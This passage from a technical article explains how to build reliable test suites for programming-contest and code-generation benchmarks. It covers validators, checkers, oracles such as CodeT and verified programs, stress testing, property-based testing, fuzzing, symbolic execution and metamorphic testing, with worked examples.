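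The researchers then recruited 67 experts in competitive programming, most of them with Codeforces ratings above 2000. Like hackers, they wrote tests to break particular wrong programs. With their tests added, the suites rejected every wrong program in the collection and still accepted every correct one. The final suites average about 47 tests per problem.

The true negative rate of 100% doesn't show how the suites would do on new programs, because the experts wrote their tests against the same programs that the researchers used to calculate it. Each problem also has few wrong programs. Even with 20 new wrong programs, a suite that accepts 14% of all wrong programs would reject all 20 about 5% of the time. A builder who wants a fairer estimate can hide some of the wrong programs from the experts and measure the rate on only those.

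AetherCode acknowledges part of this problem. It treats the perfect score as weak evidence for problems with fewer than 50 wrong programs, so a second team audited the suites for all the problems. Each auditor had won at least three ICPC gold medals and had set problems for at least two years. The auditors added missing edge cases and wrote new wrong or slow programs to see whether the tests caught them. The suites can therefore catch mistakes that weren't in the collection, but only those the auditors could think of. The paper doesn't report how many of the new programs passed before the auditors added tests.

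This approach is practical for a benchmark with a few hundred problems, which dozens of experts can cover, but a training set with 10,000 or more would need far more of their time. Using existing hacks takes less work for such a set if its problems come from Codeforces.

### Programs by language models have rarely faced hackers

The hacks in Codehacks mostly target human mistakes. Programs by language models have had little exposure to hackers, at least openly. In 2022, DeepMind's researchers submitted AlphaCode's programs only after each contest had ended. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* acknowledges that this didn't fully account for the hacking phase but considers the omission insignificant. The researchers argue that hacking matters only in some contests and that, because AlphaCode didn't hack others, the hacking phase would only have given it earlier feedback about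 edge cases. This may be reasonable for estimating a contest score, but it doesn't show how many of the accepted programs a hacker could have broken.

OpenAI also simulated its contests for *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, running the models' programs on the complete test sets for Div. 1 problems from late 2023 and 2024. *AetherCode* notes that other benchmarks, including CodeELO and LiveCodeBench Pro, send models' programs to Codeforces' own judge. These programs may have to pass tests that began as hacks of other people's programs, but no hacker read the model's code and looked for an input to break it.

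Live contests are mostly closed to programs written by AI models. A rule MikeMirzayanov announced in 2024 restricts the use of AI to solve problems in rated rounds, even for unofficial participants. The rule allows AI for practice, and uphackers can attack practice programs, so they have probably broken some that models wrote. But the "hacked" verdict doesn't show who or what wrote a program, so these cases can't easily be separated from human mistakes. Researchers can also automate the attack. *CodeHacker* and *Solvita* (2026) use language models to look for inputs that make programs fail.

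## Deciding which inputs are legal and which outputs are right

A failure on a new input shows that a program is wrong only if the problem statement allows the input and the expected output is correct. Codeforces checks both for every hack, but anyone who collects or generates tests elsewhere has to check them themselves.

A topological sort problem gives n tasks and a list of rules of the form "a before b", and asks for an order of the tasks that obeys every rule. The problem statement guarantees that the rules never form a cycle. Suppose a test generator violates this guarantee by producing three tasks with the rules 1 before 2, 2 before 3 and 3 before 1. One correct program repeatedly prints a task whose prerequisites have all been printed. No such task exists here, so the program prints nothing or runs forever, depending on how its loop is written. Another correct program follows the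 rules recursively, skips tasks it has already visited and prints 1 2 3, which breaks the third rule. Neither program has a bug. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) guarantee that test cases respect the stated format and bounds, so contestants don't have to handle anything else.

Even a legal input can lead to a wrong verdict if it has more than one right output. If a problem asks for an ordering of 1, 2 and 3 in which 1 and 2 both come before 3, then 1 2 3 and 2 1 3 are both right. A judge that only compares the output with the reference solution's will reject one of them.

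### Validators

To write a validator, the author goes through the statement and turns every promise about the input into a check. For the task problem, the validator could work like this:

1. Read n and the number of rules, and check both against their limits.
2. Read each rule and check that it names two different tasks from 1 to n.
3. Check that nothing follows the last rule.
4. Repeatedly remove a task that doesn't have to come after any remaining task. If some tasks are left and none of them qualifies, the rules contain a cycle and the input is illegal.

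Checks of format and range are easy to write. Codeforces requires a validator for every problem, and I_love_Hoang_Yen's guide to testlib, the library its problem setters use, includes a complete one with about a dozen lines of checks. Each line reads either a number, which must be within a stated range, or the space or line end that must follow it. The validator rejects input with even one extra space, which protects programs that split each line at single spaces.

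Promises about structure take more thought, especially the promise that an answer exists. *AutoCode* gives an example where the input is three numbers, X, Y and K. The task is to find two perpendicular segments, each at least K long, whose endpoints have whole-number coordinates in an X by Y rectangle. In a 4 by 4 square the diagonals are about 5.66 long, so K = 5 is legal but K = 6 is not, although both are within the stated range.

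A validator that only checks whether the rectangle's diagonal is at least K would classify both inputs correctly, but it would also accept X = 1, Y = 1000 and K = 1000. One segment of that length fits, but a perpendicular one can't be much longer than 1. In any perpendicular pair, one segment is at least as wide as it is tall, so its length is at most √2 · X, and the other is at least as tall as it is wide, so its length is at most √2 · Y. The validator should therefore check that K is at most √2 times the smaller side, but working out that condition almost solves the problem itself.

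Validators need tests too. Kattis' *Changelog* (2025) lists support for deliberately illegal inputs, which validators must reject. Draft documentation for Kattis' format gives the example of a problem whose input is one whole number from −32,768 to 32,766. The illegal inputs are 32767, the word "zero" and the line "0 0".

The draft also includes a short Python validator that rejects all three. In fact it rejects every input, because its last check refers to a function that doesn't exist, and the program crashes. Any legal test would reveal this. Two less obvious errors would remain after a repair:

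- The validator requires the number to be less than 32,766 instead of at most 32,766, so it rejects the largest legal input.
- It compares the line with a pattern that excludes leading zeros but ignores the result, so it accepts 007.

A tester therefore needs legal inputs at the limits as well as inputs that are only just illegal.

A validator that is too lax lets illegal tests into the suite, which can make correct programs fail. Someone may notice the problem when a trusted program fails. A validator that is too strict discards legal inputs, often edge cases, so more wrong programs pass and nothing draws attention to the missing tests.

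Even guidance for experienced judges can exclude legal inputs and allow illegal ones. *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026) lists the input checks for *Geometry Rush*, a problem about steering a point between a jagged ceiling and floor, each given as a line through a list of corner points. The problem statement allows neighbouring corners to have the same x-coordinate, which makes a vertical wall, and forbids a line to cross itself. The checks require "increasing x values", which, taken literally, would exclude walls, including those in the first sample. A program that divides by the difference between neighbouring x-coordinates could then pass every test, although a wall would make it divide by zero. The checks also omit the rule against self-crossing.

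AutoCode automates writing and testing validators. A language model writes 10 legal and 30 near-legal inputs and three candidate validators, and the system keeps the candidate that classifies the most inputs correctly. Since the same model labels the inputs and writes the candidates, it can misread the statement the same way both times, and the faulty validator would then get a perfect score. The mix of inputs also favours strict validators, because one that rejects everything scores 30 out of 40.

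*VeriContest* uses proofs instead. Each problem has a precondition, which formally describes its legal inputs. Each generator has a computer-checked proof that everything it produces satisfies that precondition. The proof rules out mistakes in the generator but not in the precondition. Two experts reviewed each precondition and found that 14 of the 1,006 needed correcting.

### Checkers

For a problem with one right answer, a judge can compare the program's output with the expected output. The default checker in Kattis' format splits both into words and numbers and compares them in order. It ignores spacing and, unless set to be case-sensitive, capitalization.

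Numbers with decimals need a tolerance, because two correct programs may round differently. Without one, this checker treats 0.5 and 0.50 as different answers. If the author sets both an absolute and a relative tolerance, a number passes when it meets either. With both at 10^−6 and an expected answer of 2,000,000, an output of 2,000,001 passes because its relative error is 5 × 10^−7. The absolute tolerance matters near zero, because if the expected answer is 0, no other output can meet a relative tolerance.

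A problem with several right answers needs a checker that tests the output against the problem's requirements. For the task problem, it should check that the output names every task exactly once and that the order obeys every ordering rule. Without the check that every task is present, it would accept an empty list, which breaks no ordering rule.

Optimisation problems are harder, because checking an answer also requires knowing how good an answer could be. In a guide for Codeforces setters, Zlobober discusses a problem that asks for the heaviest path between two points of a network without visiting any point twice. In the sample, the path 1 3 4 has weight 8 and the path 1 2 4 has weight 6. If the reference solution had wrongly chosen 1 2 4, a checker that only compares weights would reject a contestant who found the better path.

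Zlobober's improved checker reads the contestant's and the judges' answers with the same function, which verifies that each is a real path and computes its weight. If the contestant's path is heavier than the judges', the checker returns "fail", which means the judges should investigate their own solution. The guide also recommends checking the range of every number the contestant prints. Otherwise a list length of −5 may pass as an empty list, and a position of −42 may crash the checker.

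Kattis' format distinguishes such crashes from verdicts. A checker must exit with code 42 to accept an output and 43 to reject it, and any other code means the checker itself failed. An author can test a checker by supplying an input with one output the checker must accept and one it must reject.

AutoCode chooses its checkers much as it chooses validators, using 40 labelled cases to pick from three candidates. Each case has a legal input, the reference solution's output, a plausible output that may be wrong, and the verdict the checker should give.

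In interactive problems, the contestant's program sends queries to a judge's program, called the interactor, which responds to them. To choose an interactor, AutoCode uses a language model to generate mutants, or altered versions, of the reference solution. For example, one mutant behaves correctly on the sample but compares a point's number with a group's label where it should compare two labels. AutoCode prioritizes interactors that accept the reference solution and, among those, picks the one that rejects the most mutants.

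### Where the expected output comes from

A checker usually still needs an oracle, and each kind can fail:

| Oracle | Inputs it can handle | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One reference solution | all legal inputs | the solution may be wrong |
| Agreement among accepted programs | inputs with a single right answer | the programs may share an error |
| Slow exhaustive program | small inputs | it can't finish large ones |
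| Language model that predicts the output | short inputs, in practice | it may miscalculate |
| Agreement between generated programs and tests | inputs the model thinks of | a common misreading may win |
| Formally verified program | inputs covered by its specification | the specification may be wrong |

Of the oracles that can handle large inputs, a single reference solution takes the least effort, but even HumanEval contains some that are wrong. To guard against such errors, Verhoeff and colleagues ask for several solutions to every contest problem, developed independently and in at least two families of programming languages. They also advise authors not to share their notes on tricky cases with the other judges at first, so that they don't all approach the problem in the same way.

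A majority vote among programs is more reliable when their errors are independent. Suppose each of three programs is wrong on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on only 2.8% of inputs. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong on 10%, no better than a single program.

Programs that a judge has accepted aren't fully independent, since contestants often make the same mistakes and their programs have all passed the same tests. *X-Coder* reports a 5.27% error rate for outputs chosen by vote among model-written solutions. If those errors were spread evenly, a suite of 50 tests would have a 93% chance of containing at least one wrong output. The errors probably cluster on hard problems, so many suites would have none and others would have several.

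A slow exhaustive program tries every possibility, so it is usually simple enough to trust. For the largest-run problem from the first section, it would add up every run separately, which is too slow for 200,000 numbers but easy for ten. Even a short list can contain numbers large enough to cause errors. Three numbers of 10^9 are enough to overflow a 32-bit integer, so comparing a fast solution with the slow program on short lists can reveal that error. It can't reveal an array that is too short only for the longest lists.

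AutoCode uses this comparison when it invents new problems. A language model writes both an efficient solution and an exhaustive one, and the system keeps a problem only if the two agree wherever the exhaustive one finishes. This raised the share of correct efficient solutions from 86% to 94%. The filter removed 27% of the problems, apparently including many with correct efficient solutions, since only 14% had wrong ones. The experts' grading rules also count a solution as correct if its main idea is right, even if the code has minor errors, but a minor error in an oracle can produce a wrong expected output.

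Reference solutions also determine whether a large test is fair. In Kattis' format, the time limit must be at least twice the running time of the slowest solution that should pass, and any solution the author labels too slow must take at least 1.5 times the limit. If the slowest solution that should pass takes 0.8 seconds, the limit could be 2 seconds, and the too-slow solutions must then take at least 3 seconds. A builder who adds a larger test should time the solutions that should pass on it again.

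A language model can also predict an output without running any program. This is convenient for function-writing exercises with short inputs, but the model has to carry out every step of the calculation correctly. In the experiment by Hamidi and colleagues, wrong or weak predictions hid most of the errors that the inputs triggered. Using the model only to propose inputs, and running code to get the outputs, is safer.

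### Agreement between generated programs and tests

If there is no trusted program at all, a language model can write many programs and many tests, and a builder can look for a group of each that fit together. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, introduced this method to choose the best of a model's programs:

1. The model writes up to 100 programs for a function-writing exercise and, separately, up to 500 tests, each with an input and an expected output.
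2. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
3. Each group's score is its number of programs multiplied by the number of tests they pass. CodeT picks a program from the group with the highest score.

One exercise is to check whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while a group of 30 programs that wrongly allowed numbers equal to the threshold passed 226. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed gives scores of 13,298 and 6,780, so the correct group ranked higher despite passing fewer tests.

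The method relies on wrong programs being wrong in different ways, so that they seldom form large groups. This often holds. With code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with a single answer from 47.0% to 65.8%. The gain on the much harder CodeContests problems was small, from 0.7% to 2.1%.

On 53 of HumanEval's 164 problems, a weaker model wrote a correct program but CodeT failed to rank it first. Chen and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the model misunderstanding the problem description. One problem was to sort a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values was odd, and in descending order otherwise. The programs CodeT ranked first added up the whole list instead. For 1, 3, 2 the correct sum is 3, so the output should be 1, 2, 3, but these programs got 6 and returned 3, 2, 1.

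The quality of the tests matters too. The model InCoder solved 34.4% of MBPP's problems when CodeT used tests written by InCoder, and 50.3% when it used tests written by code-davinci-002.

Later researchers have adapted the idea to select tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a system that uses this agreement to discard tests it classifies as invalid. Harder problems require more computation. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), which uses CodeT as a comparison, cut the maximum from 500 tests per problem to 100 for the longer problems in LiveCodeBench.

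Selecting edge cases by agreement is risky. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for the largest-run problem, and 90 of them start the best total at zero. Of ten tests with correct outputs, only one uses a list of all negative numbers. The 90 wrong programs pass the other nine tests and score 810 (90 × 9), while the 10 correct programs pass all ten and score 100 (10 × 10). A builder who keeps only the tests passed by the higher-scoring group would discard the one test that exposes the error.

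### Formally verified programs

A formally verified program comes with a computer-checked proof that it meets a specification. The specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition, which describes how the output must relate to the input. VeriContest provides verified Rust programs for 722 problems from LeetCode and 284 from Codeforces, with proofs checked by a tool called Verus. The LeetCode and Codeforces judges also accepted the programs, which tests their speed and guards against some errors in the specifications.

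VeriContest derives its tests from these programs. For each problem, a language model writes generators for random inputs and for inputs aimed at likely mistakes, such as mishandled duplicates and errors at the limits. The verified program then computes the outputs. The tests average 246.4 per problem and run 99.60% of the lines in the verified programs. As explained in the second section, that coverage doesn't show that the tests would catch a forgotten case in someone else's program.

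A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be wrong if the specification allows wrong answers. In LeetCode's problem 34, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if the number is absent. The original postcondition did not rule out other negative positions, so it allowed the answer −9, −8. In problem 1276, the program must find how many burgers of two kinds use up all the tomato and cheese slices, or return an empty list if no combination works. The original specification allowed an empty list even when a combination existed.

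VeriContest looks for such gaps with tests that pair a legal input with a wrong output, which a complete postcondition must reject. The wrong outputs come from three sources:

- A language model writes five subtly wrong versions of the program. VeriContest keeps those that pass some of the ordinary tests but not all.
- A tool makes program mutants.
- If these don't produce enough wrong outputs, VeriContest alters correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list.

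The target is ten wrong-output tests for every ordinary one, but a yes-or-no problem has only one wrong output per input. If a problem has several right answers, an altered output may also be right, so someone has to review it before changing the specification. Wrong-output tests can also expose a checker that is too lax.

To run these tests, VeriContest converts postconditions into ordinary programs, which worked for 854 of the 1,006 problems. The tests exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. The tests and the experts' reviews together led to corrections in 132 specifications, or 13.1%, even though people with experience in formal verification had supervised the work. Language models can't yet reliably replace that supervision. GPT-5.5, the strongest of ten models tested, wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems but correct specifications for only 57.16%.

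This oracle also works only for problems that people and tools manage to verify. The researchers screened 3,654 problems and excluded 2,294, mostly because the problems needed features that Verus or the project didn't support, such as decimal numbers or complex data structures. Another 354 failed because nobody completed a proof in the time allowed. The problems that passed the screening were easier on average than the original set.

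### How well an automatic system agrees with official judges

AutoCode combines model-written validators and checkers with three kinds of generated input:

- Exhaustive small inputs cover every combination of small values, when the problem's format makes this practical.
- Random and extreme inputs include very large numbers, values that strain floating-point precision and inputs designed to defeat common shortcuts.
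- Inputs that cause time-outs have a structure that makes a particular slow method do as much work as possible.

The validator removes illegal inputs. AutoCode then discards duplicates and selects tests that vary in size, structure and difficulty.

The AutoCode paper compares its suites with those of four datasets on 7,538 problems. For each problem, the comparison used 26 programs written by people, half of which the original judge had accepted. AutoCode built its suites with OpenAI's o3 language model.

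| Suite | Agreement with the official verdict | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9% | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 79.9% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 80.7% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 81.0% | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 3.7% | 14.1% |

All five suites rejected correct programs more often than they accepted wrong ones. The researchers attribute this largely to illegal inputs in the older datasets. AutoCode had the lowest rates of both errors, but it still rejected about one in seven programs that the original judge had accepted.

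On 720 recent Codeforces problems, including interactive ones, AutoCode's verdicts agreed with the official ones 98.7% of the time. AutoCode accepted 1.3% of the wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of the correct ones. The paper's summary compares this result with HardTests' 81%, but that figure comes from the older problems, where AutoCode reached 91.1%. The newer test also used a stronger model, GPT-5, and programs written by language models. Only a quarter of those programs were correct, so a suite that rejected everything would have agreed with the judge 75% of the time. On 14.4% of the problems, at least one of the 33 verdicts differed from the official one.

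The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time. Without the exhaustive inputs, the suites accepted 1.7% of the wrong programs, up from 1.3%. The figure was 1.6% without the random and extreme inputs and 1.4% without those meant to cause time-outs. The different kinds of input seem to catch many of the same errors. Removing the researchers' improvements to the prompts had a larger effect, raising the share of correct programs rejected from 1.2% to 2.9%.

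Choosing validators and checkers by testing several candidates made little difference. The suites rejected 1.3% of correct programs without this step for validators and 1.4% without it for checkers. The experiment included roughly 5,900 correct programs, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is about six programs, which is less than the margin of error. The step may matter more with a weaker model, whose first attempt is more likely to be wrong. Every version in the experiment had a validator and a checker, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse the suites would be without them.

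## Generating inputs at random, exhaustively and by fuzzing

With a validator and an oracle, a computer can generate and check thousands of new inputs. Contestants have long debugged their own programs this way, which they call stress testing.

### The stress test

A contestant who suspects a mistake in a fast program writes two more programs. One is a generator that prints a small random input, and the other is a slow exhaustive solution. A script then repeats these steps:

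1. Run the generator to get a new input.
2. Run the fast program and the slow one on it.
3. Compare the two outputs. If they agree, go back to step 1.
4. If they disagree, shrink the input. Remove a number or move one closer to zero, and keep the change if the input is still legal and the programs still disagree. Stop when no such change works.

Gonzalez Rosales builds a tool of this kind in a freeCodeCamp tutorial to find a bug in a binary search. The blog post *stress testing* extends the method to problems with several right answers by replacing the comparison in step 3 with a checker.

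Here is the wrong program for the largest-run problem from the first section, which starts its best total at zero:

```python
best = 0                     # should be numbers[0]
current = 0                  # best total of a run ending here
for x in numbers:
    if current > 0:
        current = current + x
    else:
        current = x
    if current > best:
        best = current
print(best)
```

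There are 39 lists of one to three numbers chosen from −1, 0 and 1. The program fails on the three that contain only −1, printing 0 instead of −1. The right answer for the other 36 is at least 0, so the wrong starting value doesn't change the output.

How quickly a stress test finds the error depends on the generator:

| Length of the list | Values | Chance that one test fails | Tests for a 95% chance |
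|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 16% | 18 |
| 10 | −10^9 to 10^9 | 0.1% | about 3,100 |
| 1 to 200,000 | −10^9 to 10^9 | 1 in 200,000 | about 600,000 |
| 100 | −10^9 to 10^9 | 1 in 10^30 | about 4 × 10^30 |

The third generator follows the problem's constraints exactly, and a beginner might well write it first. It rarely produces a list of only a few numbers, but nearly all the failing inputs it produces are that short.

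Suppose the stress test stops at the failing input −7, −3, −12. Shrinking removes two of the numbers and moves the remaining one towards zero, leaving −1. It can't remove that number too, because an empty list is illegal. The mistake is much easier to see from −1 alone than from a long list.

MacIver (2019), who created the Python testing library Hypothesis, traces this kind of shrinking to an earlier method called delta debugging. The goal of delta debugging is a "one-minimal" input, meaning a failing input that stops failing if any single element is removed. This isn't always the shortest input that fails. If a program fails on every list of even length, a list of four numbers is one-minimal, because removing any one number leaves a list of three, which passes. But lists of two numbers also fail.

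A suite builder should keep the original input as well as the shrunk one, because the original can catch other wrong programs that the shrunk one misses. For example, a program that returns the first number whenever all of them are negative passes on −1 but fails on −7, −3, −12, where the right answer is −3.

Language models can also write the slow solution. In *NO STRESS NO GAIN*, Singh, Bhowmick and colleagues generated several exhaustive solutions per problem and used them to filter a model's candidate programs. This worked better than a majority vote among the candidates. But if the slow and fast programs rest on the same misreading of the problem statement, comparing them can't expose it.

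### Every small input, and random large ones

If the inputs are small enough, a builder can try all of them. There are 137,256 lists of one to six numbers from −3 to 3, and running them all takes a little over two minutes at a millisecond each. Allowing up to ten numbers gives about 330 million lists, which take almost four days.

Contest formats that put many cases in one file make it easy to test every small input. If a problem allows 200,000 numbers per file, a single test can hold all 19,607 lists of one to five integers from −3 to 3. A program that passes this test handles every one of those lists correctly.

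The values can also be large. The numbers −10^9, −1, 0, 1 and 10^9 form only 155 lists of one to three numbers, including the overflow example from the previous section. Testing all of these lists still misses errors that occur only on long lists.

Random inputs of maximum size fill part of that gap. They cause a program that compares every pair of numbers to time out, and they usually overflow a 32-bit sum. The builder needs only a generator and a reference solution fast enough to compute the expected outputs.

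Random inputs lack unusual structure. A quicksort that always splits the list at its first number makes fewer than 5 million comparisons on a typical random list of 200,000 numbers, but 20 billion on a list that is already sorted. Similarly, a recursive search can fail on a tree that is one long path, but a tree of 200,000 vertices built by attaching each new vertex to a random earlier one is only about 30 levels deep. Someone has to think of these structures and write generators for them.

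### Property-based testing

Programmers can also check outputs on random inputs without a slow solution. *QuickCheck*, by Claessen and Hughes, introduced a tool for the language Haskell. Programmers write down properties that a function should always have, and the tool tests each one on many random inputs. They can also define their own generators, which matters when the legal inputs have a particular structure.

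Hypothesis does the same for Python. A stress test for the largest-run problem takes three lines:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
def test_against_slow_program(numbers):
    assert largest_run(numbers) == slow_largest_run(numbers)
```

Without a slow program to compare against, the tester has to find other properties to check, and a true property can still miss the bug. For example, the answer is always at least as large as the largest number in the list, but the wrong program satisfies this on every input, because starting at zero can only make its answer too high. Another true property is that the answer for a list of one number is that number. The wrong program fails this check as soon as Hypothesis tries a negative number.

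Hypothesis also shrinks failing inputs. MacIver and Donaldson explain in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* that it records the random choices the generator made, simplifies that sequence and runs the generator again, rather than editing the input directly. This avoids a common problem with contest inputs. If the first line gives the length of the list on the second line, deleting a number from the list makes the input illegal, but rerunning the generator with a smaller length produces two lines that match.

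*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared property-based tests with ordinary example-based tests. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds for 16 of HumanEval's own reference solutions that fail on edge cases. Each kind exposed 11 of the 16 faulty solutions, and together they exposed 13.

The failures came from the ranges and shapes that the model chose:

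- For a slow recursive Fibonacci function, the property-based tests tried values up to 100 and ran out of time. The examples stopped at 35 and passed.
- For a function that replaces spaces with underscores, an example with two spaces exposed the error. The random strings never had the structure that triggers it.
- For a function that depends on whether a number is prime, the model restricted the random inputs to 1 and above. The error affects zero and negative numbers, which the examples included.

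Sixteen programs are too few to rank the two methods, but the model seems to get properties right more often than expected outputs. The researchers discarded 48 of 468 examples as wrong or broken, compared with 7 of 146 property-based tests.

Later studies gave models larger software to test. *PBT-Bench* (2026) has 100 problems based on 40 Python libraries, with planted bugs chosen because the libraries' own tests miss them. The best AI agent found 83% of the bugs. Together, the sixteen pairings of model and prompt reliably found 99.5%, so the agents missed different bugs.

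In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran two systems of this kind on ten large programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's earlier reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136. Fuzzers built specifically for compilers still reached more of the compilers' code than the better of the two systems.

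### Small changes to existing tests

Input mutation makes new tests by changing the inputs of existing ones. The builder doesn't need a generator, only some legal inputs and a way to get the right outputs for the changed ones. EvalPlus mutates inputs that a language model proposes. An earlier, influential use was in CodeContests, the dataset DeepMind built in 2022 to train and test AlphaCode.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* describes how DeepMind's researchers made new test inputs by randomly increasing or decreasing integers, swapping or changing characters in strings, and flipping bits in binary inputs. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. This raised the average number of tests per problem in the validation set from 12.4 to 203.7. The researchers also removed validation problems that had fewer than five hidden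 or generated tests, or for which those tests all gave the same output.

To measure the effect, the researchers picked 50 problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved, and examined one accepted program for each by hand. They did the same for two older collections:

| Collection | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30% | not measured |
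| APPS | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests before the changes | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests after the changes | 4% | 46% |

These are shares of the accepted programs, so they can't be converted into true negative rates. The model also had up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass the tests. The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 14%.

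The 4% figure also applies only to the validation problems, which have 190 generated tests on average. The training problems average 79 and didn't go through the same filter, so wrong programs probably pass more often there.

The researchers had far less success rejecting slow programs. Afterwards, 42% of the accepted programs were still correct but too slow, probably because the researchers started from short inputs. Codeforces doesn't display tests in full when they are longer than about 400 characters, and changing a few numbers in a short list doesn't make it longer.

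Requiring 30 solutions to produce the same output discards inputs with several right answers. It also doesn't ensure that an input is legal, since 30 programs can produce the same output for a value just outside the allowed range. This may explain many of the illegal inputs that Wang and colleagues found in CodeContests.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Ordinary input mutation doesn't learn from what it tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches and builds on the inputs that reach something new. The best-known example is AFL, now maintained as AFL++. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* describes this loop:

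1. Load the starting inputs into a queue.
2. Take the next input from the queue.
3. Trim it to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged.
4. Make many mutated copies and run the program on each. The mutations include flipping bits, adding small integers, inserting special values and deleting or duplicating blocks.
5. If a copy makes the program take a step between two pieces of code that no earlier input caused, add it to the queue.
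6. Go back to step 2.

The fuzzer saves any input that crashes the program or makes it run too long.

Suppose a program has special code for words that begin with "abc" and checks the letters one at a time. Generating words at random takes about 17,600 attempts on average to reach that code. A coverage-guided fuzzer detects when the first letter is right, because the program goes on to check the second, and it keeps that word. It can then find each remaining letter in about 26 attempts if it changes the right position.

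AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* reports a test of this effect on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to files. The starting file reached 156 blocks of code. Blind fuzzing raised this to 228, and AFL's method raised it to 1,765 in a comparable number of cycles.

Most errors in contest programs produce a wrong answer rather than a crash. AFL++ would never report the largest-run program, because it runs normally and prints 0. To catch such errors, the tester has to compare the program's output with that of a reference solution, which turns the method into differential fuzzing.

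Even then, coverage does little to guide the search towards the failing inputs. The table shows how often the program takes each of its four branches on three short lists:

| List | Starts a new run | Extends the run | Raises the best total | Leaves it unchanged | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

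The failing list runs only code that the two passing lists have already run. AFL++ also counts how often each step occurs, grouping the counts into ranges such as 4–7 and 8–15, but −1 produces no count in a new range either, so the fuzzer would not add it to the queue. Measuring the coverage of a correct program wouldn't help, because that program may differ from the buggy one only in its starting value.

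A fuzzer that compares outputs could still find this error quickly by luck, since a small mutation can turn 1 into −1. But if it starts with a list of 100 numbers, about half of them positive, it has to delete or change all the positive ones, and coverage gives it little guidance towards doing so. Similarly, in Hamidi and colleagues' experiment on language models' errors, choosing tests for coverage was little better than choosing the same number at random.

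Fuzzers that change raw bytes also waste much of their time on illegal contest inputs. Flipping one of the eight bits that store the character 3 gives another digit in only three cases. The other five give a semicolon, a letter or some other character that makes the input illegal. A practical fuzzer for contest problems therefore needs a generator that turns arbitrary bytes into legal inputs.

### Symbolic execution

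Symbolic execution uses the code to choose inputs. It runs the program with unknowns in place of numbers and collects the conditions for following a particular path, as *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) explains. A solver then looks for numbers that meet those conditions. Reversing one of the conditions leads to a different path.

For a list with a single number x, the steps for the largest-run program are short enough to do by hand:

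1. The variable "current" starts at 0, so the program begins a new run and sets it to x.
2. The program then checks whether x is greater than 0. If it is, the path condition is x > 0 and the program prints x, which is right.
3. Reversing the check gives the path condition x ≤ 0. On this path the program prints 0.
4. The correct answer is x, so the program is wrong if x ≤ 0 and x ≠ 0.
5. Together these mean x < 0, and the solver can return −1.

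Step 4 is essential because a tool that only tries to cover the second path could choose x = 0, for which the program happens to give the right answer. To be sure of finding the error, the tool needs the correct program's output.

The method is especially good at finding inputs that meet conditions random inputs almost never meet. If a program misbehaves only when x equals 912,345,678, the solver gets that number from the condition. Sinha and colleagues found programs with planted errors of this kind.

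Cadar, Dunbar and Engler showed in *KLEE* that symbolic execution could work on real software. Their tool, also called KLEE, generated tests for all 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, the basic commands of many Unix systems. On average, the tests covered over 90% of a program's lines, far more than the developers' own suite.

The main obstacle is the number of paths. A loop that makes one two-way decision per number can have 2^50 (about 10^15) paths on a list of 50 numbers. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?* (2025) describes KLEE as slow and memory-hungry on programs with many branches. A builder can limit the lists to a few numbers, but then exhaustive testing may work just as well and is much easier to set up.

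Some kinds of code are also hard for solvers. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (2026) has a language model write simpler substitutes for those parts of a program. The system then checks the resulting inputs on the original program, so a bad substitute can waste time but can't produce a false result.

### Metamorphic testing

When there is no oracle, metamorphic testing can compare a program's outputs on related inputs. *METAMON* (2025) gives the example of a program that squares numbers, which must return the same result for x and −x. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the right result for either input.

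The largest-run problem has several such relations. Reversing the list leaves the answer unchanged, and doubling every number doubles the answer. The wrong program satisfies both, since its incorrect answer of 0 stays 0. A more useful relation is that adding 1 to every number must raise the answer by at least 1, because the best run contains at least one number. The wrong program breaks this relation because it prints 0 for both the list −3 and the list −2.

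*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists as a key advantage of metamorphic testing that it can generate very many tests without anyone checking outputs by hand. This makes the method attractive for large inputs that a slow solution can't handle. But a pass shows only that the outputs are consistent with each other, so the builder still needs an oracle to produce any expected output stored in the suite.

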